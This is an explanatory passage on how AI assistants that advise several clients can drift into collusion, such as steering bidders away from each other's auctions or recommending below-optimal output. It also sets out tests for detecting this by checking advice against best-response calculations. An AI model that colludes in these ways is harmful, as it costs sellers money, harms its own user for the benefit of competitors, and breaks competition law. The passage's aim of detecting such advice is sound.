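Both vans sell whether or not Ana and Ben coordinate, so coordinating produces no extra sales. Together, Ana and Ben gain £9,000 because the sellers lose £10,000. The £1,000 difference is a net loss, because one van goes to Ben, who values it less than Ana does. Competition laws generally forbid bidders from making such an agreement themselves, and an assistant shouldn't arrange it for them.

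Some gains come from skipping work that nobody needed to do, rather than from either source. If 50 researchers with equally good projects all skip polishing their grant proposals, each saves 6 hours and the funder still awards the same grant to an equally good project. If the assistant instead persuaded 49 of them not to apply, it would save even more time, but the funder would have only one project to consider.

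Cases where the advice helps one client and hurts another are harder to judge. Suppose two clients each offer £500 for the best logo, and two designers both plan to enter the first competition. Sending one designer to the second competition gives that client a logo, but leaves the first client with one design instead of a choice of two. The provider should count both effects, and here the benefit to the second client probably outweighs the loss to the first. If both competitions already had plenty of entrants and the assistant steered some designers away only to save them work, the clients would lose choice without gaining anything.

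An assistant in one conversation may not have the information this test needs, but it can still look at the reason for its own advice. Telling Ben that a similar van is for sale next week is useful whatever Ana does. Telling him not to bid this week because Ana will be there, and because she will stay away from his auction in return, makes sense only as part of a bargain at the seller's expense.

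For advice about prices or quantities, the provider can run a more exact check. It can have the assistant advise made-up competitors with known costs and customers, calculate each one's best choice given what the others are doing, and compare that with the assistant's advice. In the experiment's market, a firm whose two rivals each produce 24.75 units does best by producing 24.75 itself. An assistant that keeps recommending 16.5 is holding its user's output down, and the gain goes to the user's competitors unless they hold theirs down too.
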